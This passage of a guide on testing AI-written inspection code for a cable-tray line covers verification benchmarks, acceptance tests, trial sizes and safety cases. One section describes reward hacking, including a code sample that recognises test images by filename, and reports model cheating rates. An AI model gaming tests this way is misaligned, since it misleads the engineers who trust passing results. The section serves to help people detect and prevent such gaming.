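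A factory can adopt this rule without the rest of the system. If an engineer changes `< 420` to `<= 420` after the tests have passed, all the tests run again, which takes seconds. SemaPLC also compares a digital fingerprint of the delivered file with that of the version that last compiled. For the tray, the fingerprint should cover settings such as the scale as well as the program file. The factory then records the results with the approved version.

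Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC with seven language models. On average, 72.6% of 117 small programs passed formal verification by a separate checker, compared with 63.9% for the best rival system. A program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of its properties, so one with five properties could violate one and still pass. But any property the checker couldn't decide counted against the program. In a separate set of SemaPLC programs, the checker couldn't decide any of the 174 properties for programs with timers.

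Fitting new code into an existing project was harder. On 65 such tasks, SemaPLC's average behaviour score was 52.2 out of 100, and the best rival's was 31.4. The score measures how many of the program's outputs matched those of a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios, some with sensor values beyond their limits. A program that didn't compile scored zero.

The checks accounted for much of the improvement. With one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score was 23.1 without any checks. It rose to 30.3 with the review against the requirements, 43.7 with compilation and 54.1 when the model could also run the program and see its outputs.

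PLCWorld reports weaker results for SemaPLC. When Kim and colleagues adapted SemaPLC to their simulator, its own checks passed the programs for 89 of the 100 tasks, but those programs succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases and broke a safety constraint in 81. The adaptation may explain part of this gap. However, SemaPLC's model also derives its test scenarios from the same requirements as its code, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that it can misread a requirement the same way in both.

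They also report that AI assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45% across several of the company's projects. The figure comes from internal project reports, and the paper doesn't explain how it was measured or whether the projects were comparable. The figure is a reason to try the tools, but a factory shouldn't plan its staffing around it.

Before the experiments, PLC engineers audited the 117 small tasks, which came from the Agents4PLC benchmark, and found defects in the test oracles of 43, more than a third. The defects included wrong constants, contradictory requirements and properties that no program could violate. Tu and colleagues eventually revised 53 tasks. A factory's own tests, which fewer people see than a published benchmark, could easily be as bad.

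A test that can't fail is hard to notice. A test for the tray program might check only that the verdict is always PASS, FAIL or CANNOT DECIDE, which is also true of a program that passes every tray. PLCWorld checked its own tests for such problems by running three groups of programs. A correct program for each task succeeded in all 473 cases. Another 72 correct programs, written differently, also succeeded, so the tests did not require one particular way of doing the job. Each of 542 deliberately wrong programs triggered the rule meant to catch it under at least one condition. A tray factory can do the same on a small scale with two correct versions of the function and a dozen broken ones.

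### Models that pass the tests without doing the task

An agent that can see the tests may find a way to satisfy them without solving the problem. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines this behaviour, known as reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose the tray factory keeps its test images in files with names such as `two_cables_03.png`. A model could write:

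```python
if "two_cables" in image.filename:
    return "FAIL", "wrong number of cables"
```

The code rejects every test tray that has two cables, but it doesn't reject any real trays with two cables on the production line. A reviewer would probably notice these two lines of code, but a subtler version could recognise the test images by their size or background. Renaming the files and taking new photographs would expose both versions.

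Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of 25 scenarios in which agents carry out ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The same model came a close second in PLCWorld, where it had no tools and no access to the tests, so a model that writes control programs well may still cheat.

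These rates don't carry over directly to inspection code, and the way an engineer words the task may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Bad examples increased cheating, and most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An engineer who rejects a program that reads file names should therefore delete it from the project folder before asking for another.

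Agents sometimes pass a test by finding the answers. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test task with information it wouldn't have in real use. A coding agent could do this if it has access to the factory's shared drive and the labelled test images are stored there.

### Who writes the acceptance tests

The acceptance tests decide whether the code can go on to a trial on the line. The quality engineer and the operator should write them, not the model that wrote the code or the engineer who prompted it. Their verdicts on the dozen awkward trays they judged before seeing any code can serve as the first dozen tests. The person from outside the project should add more tests for the heater's earth lead. A few dozen tests are enough to exercise every rule, but measuring the miss rate takes a trial with many more real trays.

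A model can still suggest cases that people might overlook, such as a cable hanging over the edge of the tray. But a person should work out each expected verdict from the specification, because a test won't catch a misreading of the specification if the code and the expected verdict share it.

The engineer can write any number of development tests and show the model all of them, but the acceptance tests should be stored where neither the engineer nor the coding agent can open them. PLCWorld is a good guide to what to withhold. It gave its models the full requirements and the permitted range of every condition, but not the exact test conditions, the evaluation code or the correct programs. Similarly, the tray model should be told that a 105.0 mm cable passes, but not that test 7 is a green cable of that length in a green connector. Withholding the requirement itself would only cause failures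 that nobody could have avoided.

When the code fails an acceptance test, the tester should report which requirement it broke without sharing the image. Even this report reveals something about the hidden trays, and after five rounds of failure and repair, the engineer and the model will have learned a good deal about them. A pass then means less than it would have on the first attempt, so the testers should prepare more trays than they need and switch to unused ones after each failure.

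## Measuring how many defects the code misses

A program can pass every acceptance test and still inspect badly, because measurements scatter and lighting varies. A few dozen test trays can't show how often the station will read a slightly short cable as long enough, or a dark red cable as brown under its lamp. To find out, the factory has to send real trays of known condition through the finished station and count the mistakes.

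### Choosing the trays

The choice of defective trays can affect the measured miss rate as much as the quality of the code does. If length readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, as in the earlier example, the station would miss about 3 in 100,000 cables that are 93 mm long and 16 in 100 that are 94.5 mm long. A trial that used only 93 mm cables would make the code look nearly perfect. To estimate the miss rate, the factory needs defective trays from production, with defects in their usual proportions. It also needs extra borderline trays to show where detection starts to fail, and should report the results for those trays separately.

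The list of defect types can start with those in the specification: no cable, two cables, a cable too short or too long, and every mismatched pair of colours. Customer complaints may reveal other types that the specification leaves out, such as nicked insulation. The code will pass every nicked cable, but the results should still include those passes, because the customer needs to know what the inspection can't catch.

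Someone who did not help write or tune the code should check each tray for defects, using a more accurate method than the camera. SPC for Excel's *Attribute Gage R&R Studies Part 2* (2010) works through a study of a pass/fail gauge in which a measuring instrument supplies the correct answer for every part. For the tray, a person can straighten the cable against a steel rule. Colour is harder to check, and a second opinion is of limited help because two inspectors can make the same mistake. In an invented example from *Drones Flying in Warehouses* (Trindade, 2022), two inspectors agree on 86 of 100 parts but are both wrong about 7 of those 86.

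As with the acceptance tests, neither the engineer who tunes the code nor the model should see the trial trays beforehand, and a corrected program needs a fresh set of trays.

The trial plan also has to define how to count CANNOT DECIDE verdicts. A defective tray with that verdict goes to an operator, so it isn't an escape. But code that returned CANNOT DECIDE for every tray would have no escapes, so the results should include how many good and how many defective trays the code left undecided.

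### How many defective trays a trial needs

If the code misses a share *p* of defective trays, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of catching any one of them, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of catching *n* different ones in a row. Code that misses 1% has a 74% chance of catching 30 in a row, so a clean result on 30 trays is weak evidence. The trial should be long enough that code with an unacceptable miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

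(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1%, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the trial needs 299 trays. If the plan allows one miss, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| To show a miss rate below | Defective trays needed with no misses | Defective trays needed with one miss allowed |
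|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers give 95% confidence, meaning that code with the stated miss rate or a higher one would pass the trial at most one time in twenty.

The factory has to choose the number of allowed misses before the trial starts. Suppose it plans for 299 trays, sees one miss and then extends the trial to 473. Code with a true miss rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Planning for 473 from the start takes more trays but rejects good code less often. A program that misses only 0.1% of defective trays would fail the 299-tray trial about a quarter of the time and the 473-tray trial 8% of the time.

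The tray line produces 50 defective trays a day, so six days would supply 300, and the code would have to catch every one. Somebody would also have to find those 300 without the code, because the reject bin contains only the defects the code caught. Checking all 60,000 trays by hand at ten seconds each would take 167 hours.

Examples of rare defects take much longer to collect. If one tray a day has a particular fault, collecting 299 examples takes 299 days, and collecting 2,995 takes more than eight years. In two months the factory could collect 59 and show that the code misses fewer than 5% of such faults.

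Photographing 30 defective trays ten times each provides less evidence than photographing 300 defective trays once each. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) simulated 105 cracks in X-ray images of welds and had five inspectors look for each one twice, about a week apart. They estimated that differences between the cracks accounted for about 91% of the variance in the depth at which a crack became visible, and differences between one look and the next for only about 2%. An inspector who missed a crack once would therefore usually miss it again. The researchers warn that treating repeated looks as independent makes the results seem more certain than they are.

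### Making defects on purpose

A factory that can't wait a year for a rare defect to appear can make examples of it. This is easy with trays because a technician can cut cables to 94 mm, add a second cable or pair a red cable with a blue connector. In other fields it is expensive. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes flawed test pieces as costly, and Xia and colleagues simulated their X-ray images partly because making more than 100 cracked welds would have been enormously expensive.

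An artificial defect may be easier to find than a real one. The simulated cracks copied the simple notches that workshops can cut, whereas cracks caused by ageing are irregular. A very narrow crack can also disappear completely from an X-ray image if it is turned a few degrees relative to the beam. In trials of remote camera inspection for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the width of a crack's opening affected detection most, while its length had little effect. A test set of wide cracks would therefore overstate how well an inspection finds narrow ones.

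The technician's short cables would probably have clean ends and lie straight. On the production line, a cable may be short because the cutter jammed and left a frayed end, which the camera measures as extra length. The technician would also cut all 299 cables to the same length with the same tool, so measuring them would be closer to repeating one test 299 times than to running 299 separate tests.

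*Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), a guide for makers of injectable drugs, accepts simulated defects if they match real ones in the properties that affect the camera image, such as size, shape and colour. The tray factory can check this by inspecting its few real examples alongside the deliberately made ones and comparing the measured lengths and colours as well as the verdicts. Edited photographs are weaker evidence than made trays because the added defects bypass the lamp and lens.

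### Agreement studies in the car industry

Industries with established inspection practices have their own trial methods, each with acceptance limits that a factory could borrow. Car makers and their suppliers use attribute agreement studies for inspections that return only pass or fail. Several appraisers judge the same parts several times in random order, without knowing which part they have, and the organisers compare the verdicts with the correct answers.

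SPC for Excel works through a study with 30 parts, 9 of them bad, and three appraisers who judge each part three times. An appraiser called Bob has 27 chances to miss a bad part and misses twice. He also has 63 chances to reject a good part and does so three times:

- miss rate = 2 ÷ 27 = 7.4%
- false-alarm rate = 3 ÷ 63 = 4.8%
- effectiveness = parts judged correctly every time ÷ all parts = 25 ÷ 30 = 83.3%

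The study also calculates kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Bob's verdicts match the correct answer 85 times out of 90, or 94.4%. Someone who failed parts as often as Bob does, but at random, would match it 57.6% of the time. Bob's kappa is therefore (0.944 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576), or 0.87. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa above 0.75 is good.

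The manual *Measurement Systems Analysis*, from the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), gives these guidelines:

| Rating | Effectiveness | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Over 90% | Under 2% | Under 5% |
| Marginal | 80–90% | 2–5% | 5–10% |
| Unacceptable | Under 80% | Over 5% | Over 10% |

Bob's kappa is good, but his miss rate of 7.4% is unacceptable. A factory that looked only at kappa would approve an appraiser who lets through about one bad part in 14. SPC for Excel calls the miss rate marginal, although it is over the limit for that rating in its own table.

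The study is also too small to show that a miss rate is acceptable. With 27 chances, a single miss gives a rate of 3.7%, so only a perfect score could earn the top rating. Even a perfect score on nine different bad parts would rule out only miss rates above 28%. The AIAG is revising its manual with the German car industry association (VDA), according to Quality Magazine, but new limits wouldn't change which miss rates a study of this size can rule out.

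An agreement study is still an easy way to find inconsistency before a larger trial. For frozen code, the trays have to pass through the station again each time, because the code would always give the same result on a stored image. A tray that passes twice and fails once probably has a cable near the limit or a reflection that comes and goes.

### Probability of detection

Specialists in non-destructive testing look for flaws such as cracks without damaging the part. They expect large flaws to be easier to find than small ones, so they estimate a curve that gives the probability of detection (POD) for each size. A common form is

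POD(x) = Φ((x − μ) ÷ σ)

where *x* is the size of the flaw, μ is the size that the inspection finds half the time, σ controls how steeply the curve rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For short cables on the tray line, *x* can be the shortfall below 95 mm. If readings scatter by 0.5 mm, μ is 0 and σ is 0.5. The station then catches 84% of cables that are 0.5 mm too short, 90% of those 0.64 mm too short and 99% of those 1.16 mm too short. The curve is more useful than a single miss rate for all short cables, because the factory can compare it with the shortfall that causes trouble for a customer. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) repeats a saying from the field that the largest flaw an inspection might miss matters more than the smallest it might detect.

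NASA requires inspections of critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft to show 90% detection at 95% confidence, often written 90/95. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted way to show this, which is to test at least 29 specimens with flaws of the target size. Setting the miss rate *p* to 10% in the sample-size formula gives 28.4, so an inspector who finds all 29 meets the requirement. The other way is to estimate the full curve of detection probability against flaw size, using at least 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes. The US Air Force prefers the curve because it is more useful, according to the website of AFGROW, a program that models crack growth.

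The 29-flaw test is much less demanding than the 299-tray trial. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* notes that a 90/95 inspection may find only about nine in ten flaws of the stated size. On the tray line, missing one defect in ten would let five through each day. The test makes more sense for cracks, since a crack larger than the target is usually easier to find. A defect such as the wrong colour of cable has no size, so the factory can't assume that most cases will be easier to find than the ones it tested.

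Detection rates should also be reported with a false-call rate. Koshti and colleagues note that an inspector who calls every part flawed has a detection rate of 100%. NASA sets no general maximum for false calls, but the guidebook's examples use 1% at 95% confidence. The tray factory can easily test its false-call rate because it has 9,950 good trays a day.

Xia and colleagues' estimates imply that an average inspector would find 90% of cracks about 53 microns deep in the X-ray images. When the inspectors could adjust the display's grey scale themselves, they missed far more cracks, so the researchers fixed the settings, repeated the viewings and left out the earlier results. The estimates therefore describe only viewing under controlled conditions. A trial of the tray code has the same limitation if production staff can change the camera settings afterwards.

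### The Knapp test for injectable drugs

Drug makers inspect every container of an injectable medicine for particles and other defects. When they replace human inspectors with a machine, they often use the Knapp test to show that the machine detects at least as much as the inspectors did. The test dates from work by Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner in 1980, which Knapp and Abramson (1990) extended to more kinds of machine.

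A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug company LEO Pharma ran the test. Its kit contained 10% defective units and 90% good ones. Five inspectors each examined the kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts per unit. A unit's detection rate is the share of verdicts that rejected it. Units with a rate below 30% fell in the acceptance zone, those from 30% to just under 70% in the grey zone, and those at 70% or above in the reject zone. Only the reject zone counts towards the result:

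reject zone efficiency = sum of the detection rates of units in the reject zone ÷ number of those units

The machine then inspects the same kit many times. It passes if its average detection rate for the units in the inspectors' reject zone is at least as high as the inspectors' own.

A machine can match the inspectors' average and still miss a whole category of defect. Suppose 80 units are in the reject zone and the inspectors' efficiency is 88%. A machine that always catches 71 of the units and never catches the other 9 has an efficiency of 88.75%, so it passes. If those 9 are the only ones with glass particles, the machine can't detect glass. Posset and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a separate comparison for each category of defect. The test also ignores any defect that the inspectors find less than 70% of the time, so the machine could miss all of those and still pass.

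LEO Pharma first ran the kit through the machine 50 times. The machine can mistake air bubbles for particles, so staff had to look through the images to confirm that it had rejected each unit for the right reason, and there were about 4,000 image sequences. A3P reports a formula that reduces the work:

number of runs = N ÷ number of units in the reject zone

N comes from published tables. For an efficiency of 88% it is 914, so 80 units need 12 runs and 30 units need 31.

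The formula treats 31 looks at each of 30 units as equivalent to 12 looks at each of 80. That may be reasonable for comparing a machine and people on one kit. But the results of Xia and colleagues suggest that repeated looks add little information about other defects, so 80 units would be much better evidence of how the machine will perform in production.

A tray factory can use the same comparison, and should also check why the code rejected trays, as LEO Pharma did. If the code rejects a tray with two cables because a reflection made one look too long, the trial would count that as a caught defect, even though the code might miss the same defect under different light.

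### How many defects people miss

Passing a Knapp test shows little if the inspectors do badly. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a Sandia National Laboratories experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80% that See cites, but they also rejected 35% of the good parts.

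*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), an earlier presentation, describes the design. The inspectors did such work regularly and had at least a year's experience. After training to 90% accuracy, they examined 100 foil tabs from components critical to detonation and safety, taking about a minute for each. They then examined 40 tabs that a previous inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. In preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others. In the full analysis, using confidence ratings to choose parts for a second inspection was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

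At the Sandia rates, inspectors on the tray line would let through seven or eight defective trays a day and reject nearly 3,500 good ones. Trays are much easier to judge than creases in foil, so inspectors should make fewer errors on them. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the usual error rate at 20% to 30% for complex inspection and about 1 in 1,000 for the simplest accept-or-reject tasks. That range is too wide to be a benchmark for trays, so the factory has to test its own inspectors at normal line speed, on the same trays it uses to test the code.

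One reason people miss defects is that they don't look at the whole part. In *Better Than Hit or Miss*, Peters, Stone and colleagues tracked inspectors' eyes in foundries. On castings up to about 38 cm across, inspectors on average failed to look closely enough at 59% of the surface to judge it. With large castings, training people to scan steadily from left to right raised coverage from 84% to 96%. But in a laboratory experiment, similar training reduced false alarms and made no significant difference to the share of defects people found.

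These error rates also limit who can label the trial trays. An inspector who misses 20% of defects can't supply the correct answers for a trial meant to show a miss rate below 1%. If the inspector and the code both missed a defect, the tray would be counted as a good one that the code correctly passed.

### Results for each type of defect

When defects are rare, overall accuracy is a poor guide and can even favour the worse of two programs. Suppose a factory inspects 10,000 trays a day, of which 50 are defective. Program A misses 1 defective tray and rejects 100 good ones, while program B misses 25 and rejects 20 good ones. A makes 101 mistakes and B makes 45, so A's accuracy is 98.99% and B's is 99.55%. A factory that chose by accuracy would install B and ship 25 defective trays a day instead of 1.

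Even the miss rate can mislead if it combines all defect types. The table below shows an invented six-day trial with 300 defective trays. For each type, the last column gives the highest miss rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with missing no defects of that type in the trial.

| Type of defect | Trays in the trial | Highest miss rate if the code catches them all |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length | 180 | 1.7% |
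| Wrong colour | 60 | 4.9% |
| No cable, or two cables side by side | 54 | 5.4% |
| One cable hidden under another | 6 | 39% |

If the code misses all six trays with a hidden cable and catches all the other defects, its overall miss rate is 2%. Many customers would accept that rate, even though the code caught none of the hidden cables. If the code catches all six, the factory still can't rule out a miss rate of 39% for hidden cables. The overall miss rate also applies only to this mix of defects. If a fault in the machine that stacks the cables made hidden ones ten times as common, the overall miss rate would rise even though the code had not changed.

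The results should therefore show how many trays the code caught, missed and left undecided for each type of defect. If a type matters but is too rare for the factory to collect enough examples, it can make them deliberately, accept a weaker claim or add another check. For the heater's earth lead, the code needs a separate trial on at least 299 examples of short leads, however well it finds wrong colours.

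### Shadow running

A trial with a prepared set can't reproduce everything that happens on a production line. In shadow running, the new code checks every tray in live production while the existing inspection still decides what ships. The system records the code's verdicts but doesn't send them to the PLC or show them to the inspector, who might otherwise start agreeing with them. Once the inspector has recorded a verdict, a second person can recheck the tray before it ships if the code's verdict was different.

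Shadow running is particularly good at revealing false rejects. Slides from a drug-manufacturing conference, PDA (2024), describe a vial inspection machine that rejected unexpectedly many good vials in production. The team could not solve the problem until it had data from about 30 batches.

The number of escapes found depends on which trays someone rechecks. Suppose 300 defective trays pass through in six days. The code rejects 250 of them, and the inspector rejects 10 that the code passed. The code and the inspector both pass the other 40.

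| Trays that someone rechecks | Defects found | Missed by the code | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the code rejected | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| Those that either the code or the inspector rejected | 260 | 10 | 3.8% |
| All trays | 300 | 50 | 16.7% |

Adding an inspector's rejects helps only with defects that the inspector can see. If each of the 40 trays has one cable hidden under another, the inspector and the camera will both miss those trays, and six more days of shadow running will still make the code look better than it is.

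The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the trays that both passed. In this example, that would be about 59,000 trays, including the 40 defective ones. A sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of containing none of the 40, and a sample of about 4,400 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. For automated inspection of injectable drugs, Posset and colleagues suggest manually re-inspecting part of a batch, for example 5,000 units. They recommend about ten seconds a unit, a break after every 30 minutes and at most four hours of inspection a day, so 5,000 units would take one person four days.

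The recheck also has to use a method that can reveal the defect. For trays, the person should lift the cable out and measure it, which takes longer than looking again. Each defective tray found in a sample of 5,000 represents about 12 in the 59,000. If the recheck finds three, the best estimate is about 35 escapes in six days, but the true number could plausibly be between 7 and 100. A larger sample would narrow the range.

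The factory can get more examples of rare defects by adding trays known to have them to the live line. Each tray needs a mark that the camera and the inspector can't see, such as a number in ultraviolet ink, and someone has to remove the tray before shipping. These trays are exposed to the same vibration, dust and changes of light as the rest of production, and the factory knows the correct verdict for each.

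Shadow running should last long enough to include every shift, product variant and cable supplier. As with the acceptance tests, any change to the code or the camera settings restarts the count.

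## The safety case for taking human inspectors off the line

By the end of shadow running, the factory has a signed review, test results and a count of the defects the code missed. Somebody then has to decide whether this is enough to let the code inspect trays without people. A safety case is a structured argument for such a decision, with evidence for each step. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that railway and car standards require one, and that medical device certifiers increasingly do too. A cosmetic check on trays hardly needs a full safety case, but even a two-page version makes the factory write down what it is relying on.

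### An argument for the tray line

The argument starts from a top claim, which for the tray might read:

> Version 12 of the tray code can decide which trays go to shipping without an inspector checking its decisions. It passes at most 2% of trays that have a defect listed in the specification.

The claim needs conditions. It covers the cosmetic version of the tray, with a 100 mm cable in one of three colours, at up to 10,000 trays a day with about 0.5% defective. The camera and lamp must be within their specified limits, and an operator must be on shift to take the trays that the code can't pass or reject. If the cable cutter wears out and ten times as many trays are defective, a miss rate of 2% means ten escapes a day instead of one, and the claim no longer covers the line even though the code hasn't changed.

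Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones, circles contain evidence, and rounded boxes contain conditions. Arrows lead from each claim to whatever supports it. This argument is short enough to fit in a table.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers every defect that matters | Customer complaints; the approvers' verdicts on awkward trays | A kind of defect that nobody has seen yet |
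| The code matches the specification | The reviewer's trace; acceptance tests | Reviewer and testers misread the same sentence |
| The code misses at most 2% of listed defects | The trial on defective trays; random rechecks during shadow running | One cable hidden under another, which camera and inspector both miss |
| The station detects its own failures | Faults injected on purpose, such as an unplugged camera | A slow drift that stays within the permitted limits |
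| People can intervene in time | Timed drills in which an operator stops the line and inspects by hand | After six quiet months, nobody remembers how |

The top claim needs all five, so more evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another. A thousand extra trial trays would not help if the specification leaves out a defect that customers care about.

The risk from camera drift is easy to underestimate. If the camera slips until the printed 100 mm mark measures 101 mm, the most that the specification allows, the station raises no alarm. Every cable then measures 1% too long, so a short cable of 94.1 mm passes. Drills matter because a slow response to a fault can also let bad cables through. An operator who takes ten minutes to react lets about 70 trays go by, and if the fault makes the code pass everything while the cutter is jammed, most of those trays could be bad.

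Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines a defeater as anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters (reasons to believe a claim is false) from undercutting defeaters (reasons to doubt it). If customers return ten trays with short cables in a week, the miss-rate claim is probably false and the inspectors should come back. If someone discovers that a technician cut all the trial's short cables to the same length, the claim may still be true, but the factory has to repeat the trial.

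Gohar and colleagues propose keeping a card for each doubt. The card records who raised the doubt and how, which component it affects, what risk remains after the remedy, and what should reopen it. A card for hidden cables might record that an operator found the problem by lifting cables out, that the tray now sits on a scale, and that a new cable supplier should reopen the doubt.

### Confirmation bias

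Britain lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and essentially a paperwork exercise that missed the key dangers. MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the inquiry also described a "culture of paper safety".

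In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson attributes such failures to a general problem, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She argues that it leads to incorrect safety cases and affects reviewers as much as authors. She considers prescriptive regulation based on past experience more effective than safety cases. Hobbs reports research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

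Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous however it is regulated.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible criticism. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) goes further and describes building a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. Its remedy is a "negative case", a systematic search for anything that calls the argument into question. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends documenting that search throughout development, because outside reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly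 near the end. It also describes a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false.

The tray factory can't yet use Leveson's alternative, because LLM-written inspection code has little history to base prescriptive rules on. It can still commission a countercase, and the inspectors are good candidates to write it. The project manager has probably already promised the savings, while the inspectors would like to keep their jobs, so they are biased in opposite directions. The factory could give two inspectors one week to find defective trays that the code passes, and pay them for each new kind of defect they find. The manager would then have to answer every finding in writing.

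A long list of answered doubts can mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn that poorly documented defeaters let people game an audit and project false confidence. Someone could presumably do this by raising ten easy objections and leaving out the hard one. Some bad arguments are also easy to accept because they appear to draw on experience. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of calling a drone safe because its last 100 flights went well. A similar argument for the trays would cite a month without complaints, when some customers may not have opened their boxes.

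### How much a second check adds

Managers and inspectors often disagree about whether it is worth keeping people as a second check. The answer depends on how often people miss the same trays as the code:

combined miss rate = code's miss rate × share of the code's misses that people also miss

The table uses the tray line's 50 defective trays a day, a 2% miss rate for the code and the industry average of 20% for people.

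| Who checks each tray | Escapes a day |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10 |
| Code alone | 1 |
| Both, with unrelated errors | 0.2 |
| Both, if people always miss half of what the code misses | 0.6 |

In the last row, the code misses an average of one tray a day. Half of these are trays that people always miss, such as those with a hidden cable, which adds 0.5 escapes a day. People miss the other half at their usual rate of 20%, which adds 0.1. People therefore still remove 40% of the code's escapes, compared with the 80% expected if their errors were unrelated to the code's.

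The manufacturer's argument is about inspection time. At ten seconds each, rechecking the 9,851 trays that the code passes each day takes about 27 hours of work. This catches 0.8 defective trays a day if the inspectors' errors are unrelated to the code's, and 0.4 if they overlap, so each catch takes between 34 and 68 hours of work. Few factories would pay for that much labour to catch a mismatched colour. It might be worth paying for to check the heater's earth lead, but the mechanical gauge would probably be cheaper. Inspectors would also add nearly 100 false rejects a day if they wrongly rejected 1% of good trays.

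Rechecking only the rejected trays can do more harm than good. If an operator glances at the day's 149 rejects, puts back whatever looks fine and misses 20% of the defects, about 10 of the 49 defective trays will ship. With the one that the code missed, almost 11 defective trays escape each day, more than if people inspected without the code. The operator should therefore overrule the code only after measuring the cable and comparing the colours under a good lamp, which takes about 75 minutes a day at 30 seconds a tray.

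### Defects that no rule mentions

The arithmetic so far covers only defects listed in the specification. Suppose a worn mould starts to leave a sharp edge on one tray in 200. The code checks only the cable and connector, so it passes all 50 of these trays every day. The top claim is still true because it covers only listed defects, but the factory is shipping trays that cut people's fingers.

An inspector whose instructions mention only cables may still feel the sharp edge when picking up the tray. Even someone who notices one sharp tray in ten has a 99.5% chance of noticing at least one of the first 50. That person can then tell the moulding department, which fixes the cause. For new defects, this early warning is worth more than removing individual trays.

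The factory can replace part of this ability by having a person check a sample of accepted trays for anything wrong, without a checklist. Suppose that person notices four out of five sharp trays in the sample. If they check 100 trays a day, they take two and a half days on average to find a sharp one, and the line has made 125 sharp trays by then. If they check 500 a day, they take half a day on average, and the line has made 25.

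A neural network trained on images of good trays could also flag whatever looks unusual, without anyone having to describe the defect first. It checks every tray, but only the parts in the camera's view, so an overhead camera would miss a sharp edge under the rim. The people who pack the trays still touch each one, and they can report anything odd if they have a simple way to do so and someone takes the reports seriously. The sample should be larger for a few days after an upstream change, such as a new mould or cable supplier.

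Even together, these measures may be slower to detect an unlisted defect than a person who handles every tray. The safety case should record the difference as a remaining risk, with the name of whoever accepted it. If an unlisted defect could injure someone, that is a reason to keep people on the line longer than the miss rate alone would justify.

### People who watch a machine that is usually right

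Keeping an inspector to back up the code is less cautious than it looks, because people do this job worse than their record in ordinary inspection would suggest. One reason is that their attention fades. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report an occasional double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

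Rare targets are also easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many such misses were hasty responses, which people corrected if they had the chance. But in later experiments with harder, more realistic baggage images, the misses persisted even when people could correct their responses. Inspectors should be able to call back the last tray, but they will still miss some defects.

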